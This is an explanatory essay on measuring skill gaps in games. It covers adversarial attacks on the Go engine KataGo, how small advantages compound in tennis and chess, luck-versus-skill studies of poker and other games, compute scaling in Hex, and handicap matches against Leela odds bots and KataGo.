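Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which let the game end while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. They then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

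The second adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that already makes it much stronger than any human. It lost somewhat less often with more search, but still lost 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

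Yet the adversary is a terrible Go player that loses to human amateurs. The results form a cycle, since the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats every human in normal play. No single rating can represent this. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo puts it about 620 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs put it far below.

Humans could copy the method. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, free stones that the weaker side places before play begins. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Others have since used the same idea against several other leading Go engines.

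### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from positions with these ring-shaped groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the new version, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for over a year and included more kinds of ring. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in each of which they trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new engine around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from the type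 that KataGo used. This engine beat professionals in two games out of three.

In each case they then trained a fresh adversary against the finished defence.

| Engine attacked | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
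| New engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the arms race, it lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already faced, as long as it did some search. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every defended engine, and nearly all the reliable attacks used some form of ring. An exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

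In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, KataGo's developer explains that this simple flaw is hard to remove because ring-shaped groups come in an enormous number of varieties. They differ in size, in what is inside the ring, and in how many moves each side needs to capture the other. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but they come up often enough in self-play for KataGo to learn them. Rings are rare in self-play, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Any one adversary probably finds only one or two of the many flaws.

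Nearly all of Tessa's arrows point from the amateur to KataGo, but the arrows for a small cluster of positions point the other way. Those positions almost never come up in normal games, and the adversary's only skill is reaching them.

### Average and worst-case skill

A rating measures an agent's average skill, or how well it does against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case skill is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. Game theorists call the gap between an agent's worst-case result and that of perfect play its exploitability. Nobody can calculate exploitability for a game as large as Go, but a successful adversary gives a lower bound.

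The two can be very far apart. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He asked for it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the other two, but said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). So Shin, after months of preparation, needed two extra stones to compete, whereas Pelrine had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap. Pelrine faced an older KataGo, but a few years of improvement can't account for an eleven-stone difference.

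Wang and colleagues see their result as a problem for the spinning-top theory, which suggests that contests involving very strong players should be mostly transitive. The conflict is partly a matter of definition. Czarnecki and colleagues claim only that each layer as a whole does better than the layers below it, not that every strategy in it beats every weaker one. They also warned that learning programs might suffer more from cycles than humans do, and mentioned exploits people had already found in programs for video games. Still, a weak player can reliably beat KataGo, a very strong one, which contradicts the practical lesson many readers would draw from the theory.

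It took a deliberate search to find these flaws. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either flaw. A forecaster can therefore still rely on KataGo's rating to predict how it will do against an ordinary opponent, but not against one who has practised against a copy of it or learned the trick from someone who did.

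It is also unclear how many other agents have flaws like this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. The attack also depends on KataGo never learning from its defeats, since each version plays with a fixed network. Humans can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest that engines might become safer if they, too, could keep learning while an opponent looks for a way to beat them.

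## How small advantages add up, and what limits them

A strong player like KataGo can beat an ordinary opponent without brilliant moves, because being slightly better at each decision is enough to win most short contests and nearly all long ones.

### From a point to a match

Suppose two players play a series of points, and the better one has a 55% chance of winning each point, regardless of how the others turn out. The better player wins a majority of 101 points about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 points about 99.9% of the time.

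This happens because random swings grow more slowly than the better player's expected margin. Over n points, the better player expects to win 0.05 × n points more than half, while the typical random swing (the standard deviation) is about half the square root of n. With 101 points, the expected margin and the typical swing are both about 5, so the weaker player wins roughly one match in six. With 1,001 points, the margin is about 50 and the typical swing is about 16, so the weaker player needs a swing about three times the typical size to win, which is very rare.

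The square root also means that a small edge takes many points to add up. A player with a 51% chance of winning each point needs about 2,500 points to become an 84% favourite.

A 55% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of 35 points, 84% to about 290, and 99.9% to about 1,250. Each player's skill is the same in all three cases, and only the length of the match differs. A rating gap therefore depends on the length of the contest as well as on the players.

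Tennis has several layers of scoring that each do the same job. A player wins a game by taking at least four points and leading by two, a set usually by taking six games, and a match by taking two sets out of three or three out of five. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, treat this scoring system as a statistical test of who is better, which sometimes gives the wrong answer because the number of points is finite. If a player wins each point with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the chance of winning a game is

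G = p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ × p²/(p² + q²)

The first part covers games that end before the score reaches three points each. The second part is the chance of reaching three-all, multiplied by the chance of winning from there. From three-all, a player who takes the next two points wins the game, and if the players split them they are back where they started, so the last fraction contains only p² and q².

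Applying the same reasoning to sets and matches gives these figures for a player who wins 55% of points:

| Unit of play | Better player's chance | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 55% | 35 |
| Game | 62% | 90 |
| Set | 81% | 260 |
| Best of three sets | 91% | 400 |
| Best of five sets | 95% | 520 |

The table leaves out the advantage of serving, but including it changes the results little. Newton and Keller (2005) calculate in *Probability of Winning at Tennis I. Theory and Data* that a player who wins 60% of points on serve and 50% on return, or about 55% overall, wins 95.1% of five-set matches. If the split is 80% and 30%, the figure is 91.4%. They also compared the game formula with real results. Pete Sampras won 73% of the points he served at the 2002 US Open. The formula predicts that he would win 93% of his service games, and he won 95%.

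Tennis's layered scoring adds some noise, because some points count for more than others. Inpredictable's *Tennis matches and luck* (2014) quotes a finding by the journalist Carl Bialik that in 7.5% of men's matches, the winner had won fewer points than the loser.

### When points are not independent

Roger Federer won 54% of the points he played and almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches, according to his graduation speech at Dartmouth College (2024). His small advantage in points became a large advantage in matches, but a smaller one than the simple model predicts. *Close tennis matches are long tennis matches* (mpaldridge, 2021) puts a player's chance of winning with 54% of points at 87% over three sets and 92% over five.

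Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over opponents. A player who wins 58% of points against half the field and 50% against the other half averages 54%. This player wins about 98% of three-set matches against the weaker half and 50% against the rest, or 74% overall. The extra points against weaker opponents add few match wins, because the player would win most of those matches anyway.

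The same thing can happen within one pairing if form varies from day to day. Suppose the better player wins 57.5% of points on four days out of five, but is ill on the fifth and wins only 45%, so the average is still 55%. This player wins about 78% of 101-point matches and 80% of 1,001-point matches. Making a one-day match even longer can't raise that above 80%, because extra points average out luck that affects single points but not luck that affects the whole match, such as illness.

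In professional tennis, the result of each point seems to depend only weakly on the points just before it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Tennis's quirky scoring system can lead to some oddball results* notes that a player's chance of winning a point shifts with the results of earlier points. Newton and Keller cite an analysis of four years of Wimbledon matches, which also found that points aren't independent, but that the dependence is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

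Chess is further from the simple model because the result isn't a sum of good moves, and one blunder can undo thirty accurate ones. But the risk of a blunder adds up over a game. A player who avoids a losing mistake on 99% of moves gets through 40 moves without one about 67% of the time, while a player who avoids it on 99.9% of moves does so 96% of the time. This difference of less than one percentage point per move would be hard to notice while watching, but it decides a large share of the games.

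The attack on KataGo exploits a more extreme kind of dependence. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups in game after game, so its many small advantages elsewhere on the board never add up.

### How chance dilutes skill

Many games also involve luck, through dice or shuffled cards. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) set out to measure how much luck matters, partly because many countries regulate games of chance more strictly than games of skill. Courts often ask whether a game depends "predominantly" on chance, but they had no agreed way to tell.

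Their method starts with Elo ratings. For each game they took a set of results, from 4.25 million chess games to about 190,000 two-player online poker tournaments, and chose the K factor that made the ratings predict the results best. They then measured how widely the ratings spread among people who had played at least 25 matches. In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best-fitting ratings are all nearly equal, and the spread widens as skill matters more.

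To get a halfway mark, they replaced a random half of the chess results with coin tosses (allowing for draws) and rated the players again. They call this artificial game 50%-chess.

| Game | Win rate of a player one standard deviation better | Predicted win rate, 99th percentile against 1st | Matches needed for that one-deviation edge to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 83% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 78% | 99.7% | 1 |
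| Chess | 73% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 56% | 79% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 54% | 69% | 89 |
| Poker (two players) | 53% | 67% | 105 |
| Crazy Eights (two players) | 52% | 60% | 239 |

The last column shows how many matches it takes for the better player to have a 75% chance of winning more than half. Each poker "match" is a tournament that lasts until one player has all the chips, so even 105 matches take a lot of play. By this measure, poker depends on skill about as much as chess would if coin tosses decided three out of four games.

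The table's figure of 79% for the most unequal pair can't be right, because nobody can score more than 75% at 50%-chess, as in the earlier coin-toss game. It comes from ratings that assume additivity. Duersch and colleagues recalculated it with a corrected formula and got 72%.

The study doesn't conclude that skill is unimportant in poker, because in every two-player game it tested, players' past results helped to predict their next one. Professional players can make a living from a small edge because they play an enormous number of matches and look for weak opponents. The average rating difference between two poker opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 in chess.

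The measure depends on the players as well as the rules. If every chess player had exactly the same skill, the method would classify chess as a game of chance. Something close to this can happen at elite events. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) examined ten players who took part in the Tata chess tournaments in two different years and played 13 games each time. None of the factors used to predict their results was statistically significant, because 13 games against opponents of similar strength are too few for differences in skill to show clearly. The table also doesn't prove that Go involves less luck than chess, because the Go results came from a public website whose users may have differed more in ability.

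### Luck that a bigger gap can't overcome

A forecaster dealing with a very large gap needs to separate two things that the spread of ratings combines. In some games the weaker player often wins because the players are close, and a big enough gap would put an end to that. In others, chance decides a fixed share of the games whatever the gap. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, give each its own number:

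P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here s is the difference between the players' skill scores, and P is the better player's chance of winning. The luck parameter, α, is the share of games that pure chance decides. Even an infinitely good player loses half of those. The depth parameter, β, is the number of skill levels separating a typical pair of competitors. One level is a gap of about 174 Elo points, at which the better player wins 73% of the time.

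The model was fitted to results from six sports and games and to records of social hierarchies in people and animals. The sports and games were shallow, ranging from 0.68 levels in Scrabble to 1.77 in a video game, with chess at 1.17. The hierarchies were much deeper, with over 100 levels in one group of captive hyenas. None of the sports and games gave strong evidence for the α kind of luck.

Such luck may still exist. Sports leagues and tournaments mostly pair people of similar strength, and in a close contest an upset looks the same whether it came from pure chance or a small skill gap. Jerdee and Newman point out that high luck and low depth therefore fit such data about equally well. Only very unequal games can separate the two explanations, and people seldom play them. Chess has some, and in Sonas's data the favourites won nearly all of them, so pure luck can be worth at most a percent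 or two to the weaker side. For most other activities, nobody has comparable data.

### How many poker hands it takes

Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, measured how long skill takes to show in ordinary online poker, where players bet real money on each hand. They used a year of records with 456 million results, one for each player in each hand. They ranked players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then compared the best and worst groups on hands from the next six months. If they had used the same hands for both steps, lucky players would have counted as skilled and their luck would have counted again as proof.

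For each comparison, they drew a number of hands at random from each group, checked which group had won more money, and repeated this 25,000 times. The top 1% of players were ahead of the bottom 1% in 75% of trials once the sample reached 1,471 hands. The top 10% needed 6,512 hands to be ahead of the bottom 10% as often.

They chose 75% because the better player would score that if skill decided half the contests and a coin toss decided the rest. This is a low standard for an individual forecast, which would be wrong one time in four. By the square-root rule, being right 95% of the time takes about six times as many hands, or nearly 9,000 for the most unequal groups.

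The same data show that a real skill can be almost invisible in individual records. A player's win rate in the first half of the year explained only about 2% of the variation in win rates in the second half. Potter van Loon and colleagues then pooled the players by past performance into a hundred groups, each with about 2.1 million hands in the first half. Across these groups, the earlier win rate explained 67% of the variation, because pooling had averaged out most of the luck.

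### Ceilings and perfect play

A long match with little luck may not produce a large gap between the players' results, because some games don't allow one. In tic-tac-toe, even a superintelligence has no advantage on any move against a careful player, so no advantage can accumulate over the match.

Perfect play means never turning a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. In a game that is drawn from the start, this guarantees at least a draw, but a win requires a mistake by the opponent. Against an opponent who makes a losing mistake in only one game out of ten, even a perfect player is just 35 Elo points ahead. Greater intelligence could help by steering the game towards positions where the opponent goes wrong more often, but it couldn't win the games in which the opponent makes no losing mistake. (A material handicap can change this, by making the starting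 position lost for one side.)

Games differ greatly in how wide a range of skill they allow. William Robertie, a backgammon champion, proposed counting how many steps separate the worst player from the best, where each step is a gap at which the better player wins 70% to 75% of the time. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) combines Robertie's figures with later rating data and gives about 40 steps for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 or 2 for poker. These estimates are rough, and Jerdee and Newman object that the count tends to grow with the number of players in the sample, since a larger group will contain more extreme players. But the order is plausible, and it shows why experience with one game is a poor guide to another. The gap between an amateur and the best chess engines covers more than a dozen steps, which on these estimates is far more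 than the whole range in poker.

A forecaster needs to know how many steps are above the weaker player, and there may be few even in a deep game. In checkers, nearly all eight steps are above a complete beginner, while a champion may have one or none left to climb.

### Computing power and the ceiling in Hex

We can seldom measure how far an agent is from perfect play, because nobody knows what perfect play is in chess or Go. Hex is an exception on small boards. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine cells wide.

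In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks by self-play to play Hex on boards three to nine cells wide, varying network size and length of training. He saved copies at different stages, which gave him 2,800 agents, and had agents on the same board size play 1,024 games per pair, with each agent moving first in half of them. Hex has no draws and the first player can always win, so two perfect players would split their games evenly. Jones used the Hex program MoHex to fix the top of the Elo scale at zero, so every imperfect player has a negative rating.

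At first, extra training did almost nothing and the agents played at random. Then their ratings rose steadily, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power, until they leveled off at zero. In the range where ratings were rising, an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games.

Jones mentions a toy model with the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times out of three. This is the Bradley–Terry model with computing power as strength, so a tenfold advantage would give exactly 400 Elo points. The measured slope was a little steeper. Jones suggests that the winner at Hex might be whoever picks the better strategy from a pool whose size depends on computing power, but says the match may be a coincidence.

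The ratio of two agents' computing power only matters until both play perfectly. After that they split their games, even if one used a thousand times as much computing power as the other. Perfect play required about seven times as much computing power for each cell added to the board's width, so a tenfold advantage could make no difference on a small board but win most games on a larger one.

Agents can also use computing power during a game, to search more positions before each move. On the nine-cell board, an agent with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This held until the agent was barely searching. Someone who compared only two agents' training, or only their search, could therefore misjudge which was stronger.

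These results are from 2021 and cover one simple game and one training method, and Jones wondered whether such smooth progress was peculiar to Hex. The later attack on KataGo is a reason for caution, since the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched more than two thousand times as many positions. Extra computing power helped much less there than in Hex because the problem was a specific blind spot.

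### From the gap to a forecast

Suppose A has won 91% of single games against B, a gap of 400 Elo points, and a forecaster has to predict an eleven-game match. If the result of each game is independent of the others, A wins the match more than 99.9% of the time. If A instead loses every game in weeks when A is ill and wins every game in other weeks, and the match takes place within one week, A's chance stays at 91%. A's overall record is the same in both cases, so the forecaster has to check whether B's wins came in clusters. The same problem arises in forecasting contests between people and AI systems if many of the questions depend on one election or one war.

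Suppose a new player C, with ten times A's computing power, replaces A. In Hex, below the ceiling, that would put C about 500 points above A and 900 above B. But if A already played perfectly, C would do no better. And if chance decided 10% of the games, C could never win more than 95% of single games, however large the gap.

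## How large a handicap makes an unequal game even

When one player wins every even game, the results set only a lower limit on the gap between the players. Giving the weaker player a head start lets the results measure the gap, and the break-even handicap is the one at which both players score 50%. Near that handicap, a hundred games can locate the break-even point to within about 70 rating points either way. But the handicap is measured in knights or Go stones, and the number of rating points each is worth varies.

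### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, the blogger who puts his own rating at about 1100, played Stockfish 14 on lichess at its strongest setting, where the engine takes about a second per move. He uses the results to argue that enough extra resources can beat a smarter opponent, including an AI.

When Stockfish started without its queen, its human opponent won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering his own queen. He avoided leaving pieces unprotected and traded pieces whenever he could. By the traditional count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), he began with 39 points against 30. Once all the knights and bishops are traded, the count is 27 to 18. His lead is still nine points, but that is now 50% of the engine's remaining material, up from 30%, and the engine has fewer pieces to make threats with.

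One human player won about half his games against the chess engine Stockfish when it started without its two bishops. When it started without a rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and he first won roughly 30 games later. When it started without a knight, he lost every game.

By the Elo formula, the two-bishop handicap cancelled the whole nominal gap of 2,449 Elo points. The rook handicap, with which he won about 2% of games, was worth about 1,770. That difference is surprisingly big, since the traditional count values two bishops at 6 points and a rook at 5. titotal's explanation is that the rook starts shut in a corner, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the material by the time the rook could join the game.

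Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played and organised many odds games, uses different values for the starting position. In his *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Two bishops are then worth 7, nearly as much as a queen and far more than a rook, which fits titotal's results much better.

### Knight odds and the Leela bots

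Stockfish isn't designed to play without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine of similar strength. Volunteers have built versions of it that learned to play with this handicap by playing against programs that imitate humans. By December 2025 these bots had played over a million games on lichess.

This training quickly improved results. According to *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best previous engine result in official knight-odds matches against grandmasters at the same time limit was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes two later matches at fast time limits. In March 2024, David Navara beat an ordinary Leela network with 6 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, scored 1 win, 6 losses and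 7 draws against a network trained for odds. The human score fell from 70% to 32% in nine months, a swing of nearly 280 Elo points.

A break-even handicap depends on how well the stronger side plays from behind, which is partly a separate skill from playing well from an even position. If an engine fails to overcome a given handicap, the result shows a limit only for that program at that date, and a better-prepared program might overcome it.

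Slow games were closer. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played eight knight-odds games against Leela with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he was ahead in three of the draws but chose to repeat moves, so the 4.5 to 3.5 score probably understates how strong his positions were. Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* as noting that Leela scored evenly without its kingside knight but struggled without its queenside knight.

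### Nakamura's three matches

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, played three matches against the bots in 2025. He drew a match at bullet chess, the fastest kind, against Leela playing without its queen. The other two matches were blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that at knight odds Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, for a score of 12.5%. That was better than the 4% that players in the world's top 50 had scored, without a win, in 80 earlier games against the same version.

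*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the rook-odds match, which Nakamura lost by 9.5 to 4.5. He had expected the bigger handicap to help him more. By the Elo formula, his results were equivalent to being 338 points weaker than the bot at knight odds and 130 points weaker at rook odds, so moving from knight odds to rook odds gained him about 210 points. The conditions weren't identical, because the bot had a faster graphics card for the rook match and Nakamura had White, which normally goes to the side giving odds, in eight of the 14 games.

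### Jerusalem and the queen-for-knight prize

The best test of rook odds at a slow time limit took place on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games between Leela and 19 players at a chess club. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. The humans played for prize money and had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Most used real boards and entered each move online only when they were sure of it. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer, playing up to 12 games at once.

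Leela won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In the 17 games against titled players, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, for a performance rating of 2417. Nobody beat it with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure of move quality, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge from March 2026, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Players had to complete the games within 16 hours. With three minutes per game, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above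 2700, finally won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14, despite a losing record on his first day. The runner-up, International Master Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25.

Kaufman then opened a similar contest in which the bot gives up both knights, which should be a slightly larger handicap. He expected only a player of roughly Xiong's class to win it.

### Break-even ratings for the Leela bots

The table lists results and estimates from the Leela project and Kaufman. The break-even rating is the rating a human would need to score 50%.

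| Leela starts without | Human's time | Break-even rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s per move | About 2600 FIDE | Estimate from a few games |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | About 2400 FIDE | 31 games, with a performance of 2321 |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s per move | Perhaps 2000 FIDE | 5 games, with a performance of 1743 |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s per move | About 550 points above the average of the top-50 players who tried | 80 games |
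| Rook | 3 min + 2 s per move (mostly) | About 2900 | 59 games against top-50 grandmasters |
| Queen (human starts without a knight) | 3 min + 1 s per move | About 2580 FIDE blitz | Over 400 games |
| Queen | Blitz | Close to International Master level | Estimate |
| Queen | 1 min | About 3350 lichess bullet | 446 games against players rated over 3000 |

The last row uses Lichess bullet ratings, which run far above FIDE ratings. 3350 was about the rating of the site's best bullet player when Kaufman made the calculation in January 2025.

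How much a queen handicap helps the weaker player depends greatly on which engine gives it. titotal, rated about 1100, won 90% of his games against Stockfish when it played without its queen. Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster rated 2532 and once fifth in the world, lost 3 to 1 to the queen-odds bot LeelaQueenOdds in three-minute games in July 2025, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025). Ehlvest blamed his loss mainly on moving faster than he needed to. Time pressure explains part of the contrast with titotal, who doesn't mention playing with a clock.

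### The same knight is worth more between strong players

The number of rating points a handicap cancels depends on the players' level. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of how much a knight is worth at different levels, based largely on his experience of giving odds to students.

| Player giving a knight | Player who breaks even | Value of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Much stronger player | About International Master level | About 1,000 |
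| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
| Slightly stronger child | Average eight-year-old | Perhaps 50 |

Kaufman's explanation is that weaker players are more likely to blunder a piece or more, so an extra knight at the start often doesn't last. A rough calculation shows why this changes the exchange rate. To win back three pawns' worth of material over 40 moves, the stronger player must lose 0.075 pawns less per move than the weaker one. Grandmasters in slow games lose about 0.20 pawns per move on average, so the stronger player would have to cut that by more than a third, which takes a large difference in skill. If two beginners each lose about a full pawn per move, one only has to be 7.5% more accurate. (Real games are harder on the odds-giver than this, because the side with more material can trade pieces and leave fewer chances for error.)

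We can also describe a large gap by counting steps of knight odds. By these estimates, four steps lead from a player rated 900 to one rated 2400, and a fifth leads to an opponent about 1,000 points higher. This measure doesn't rely on the Elo formula's assumption that rating gaps add up, but handicaps may not add up either.

titotal's result suggests that they don't. From his level, three steps lead to a 2400 player and a fourth to roughly the level of an engine. If the handicaps simply added up, he would need four knights, or 12 units on Kaufman's scale, to break even. He needed two bishops, or 7 units. One likely reason is that each extra piece makes it easier to trade down to a simple win. Another is that Stockfish doesn't look for the mistakes an 1100 player is likely to make. titotal himself suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at giving him odds, by choosing traps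 that would catch him.

This amateur broke even with a two-bishop handicap against an engine that wasn't built to give odds, so that handicap doesn't measure the gap between an amateur and the best possible chess player.

### How much extra time helps the human

The Jerusalem games also allow an estimate of how much thinking time is worth. Between February and December 2025, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds per move. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes, Leela's performance rating was 2321. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so the humans used nearly all the extra time, and it was worth about 590 rating points to them.

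Leela Chess Zero's report on the event rounds this to 600 points, compares it with a usual estimate of about 500 for the difference between blitz and slow chess, and suggests that time matters more in games played at odds. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Against the titled players in Jerusalem alone, Leela performed at 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points, no larger than usual.

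Even one extra second per move makes a visible difference. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the bot's performance was over 100 points higher at the faster time limits than with three minutes plus one second per move. Humans took more than 70 moves on average to beat it, so the extra second added over a minute to their three minutes. Practice may partly explain humans' better results in the slower games, since most of those games involved players who had already tried the faster ones.

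Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about even with the knight-odds bot if he had ten minutes plus five seconds per move. If so, roughly tripling his time would be worth about 340 points, more than the 210 he gained when Leela gave up a rook instead of a knight. A claim like "grandmasters lose to Leela at knight odds" therefore needs to specify a time limit. It was true of nearly every grandmaster who tried it at blitz in early 2025, but not of Benjamin in slow games that January.

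### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, two handicap stones are worth roughly 18 points of territory. Son reports that Shin Jin-seo chose a two-stone handicap for his match against KataGo because he thought three stones would give him the advantage.

Other people expected Shin Jin-seo to need more than two stones to beat KataGo. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat* reports that KataGo had never lost to a professional at two stones in unofficial matches, and that some professionals had lost even with four. According to The Korea Times, some analysts thought he might need six. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program at two stones in practice.

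Shin won two of the three games. Three games are too few to settle the break-even handicap, but the margins add some information. Shin resigned the first game when he was 28.8 points behind, so KataGo had made up about 47 points. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo made up about 14 and 7 points in those games. The margins are only a rough guide, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety. Still, they suggest that two stones is about right for Shin and that six would be far too many.

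The computer estimate shown to viewers gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. That estimate assumes both sides play at the engine's level. Taken literally, it means two stones are worth about 800 Elo points between two equal engines. If stones, like knights, are worth less between weaker players, two stones probably offset a gap of less than 800 points between KataGo and Shin.

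Shin also said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Leela's odds bots became much stronger once they learned to complicate games they were losing. A Go engine with similar training might be able to give the best humans more than two stones, but the extra risks could backfire.

The handicap a human needs also depends on preparation. In the second game, Shin chose a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, humans would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

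### Time and hardware as handicaps

Most of these matches added a second handicap by giving the engine much less time. Benjamin had about two minutes per move over a 40-move game, roughly a hundred times as long as the 1 to 1.5 seconds Leela took. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in the Go match, Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during Shin's turns. The second game lasted about 300 moves and four hours and 50 minutes, so Shin used at least four hours and KataGo at most 50 minutes.

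Nobody knows how much more material these engines could give up if they had as much time as the humans. After the first three games against Benjamin, Leela's operators raised its search limit from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000. It outscored him over the remaining five games, and then played about 500 games against other people without a loss on the board. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement after the change could be a coincidence. More search may not always help. Kolby Mcgowan, who works on the bots, explains in the discussion of Kaufman's announcement that a long enough search finds the answers to Leela's tricks, so the bot stops playing them.

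Time can also be the only handicap, which avoids having to value pieces. Kovaci, in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, matched the old engine Houdini 6 against newer ones, and Houdini scored 50.6% over 400 games. If it had a hundred times as long to think, as the title implies, that advantage almost exactly offset the newer engines' average superiority. Stockfish 17 scored 62.5% against Houdini, so an even match between those two would probably require a larger time ratio, although 20 games are too few to be sure.

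A time ratio of this kind is harder to interpret for people than for programs, because people can't keep the same concentration over a hundred times as many hours.

### How firm the figures are

The Jerusalem result has a wide margin of error because it comes from only 31 games. Leela scored 71%, and statistical uncertainty alone allows a performance between about 2220 and 2460. More games of the same kind also wouldn't remove some biases. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the true figure may be higher. Leela also accepts early draws by repetition when the opening goes badly, because it plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50%. Weaker players take those draws, which lowers its performance against them.

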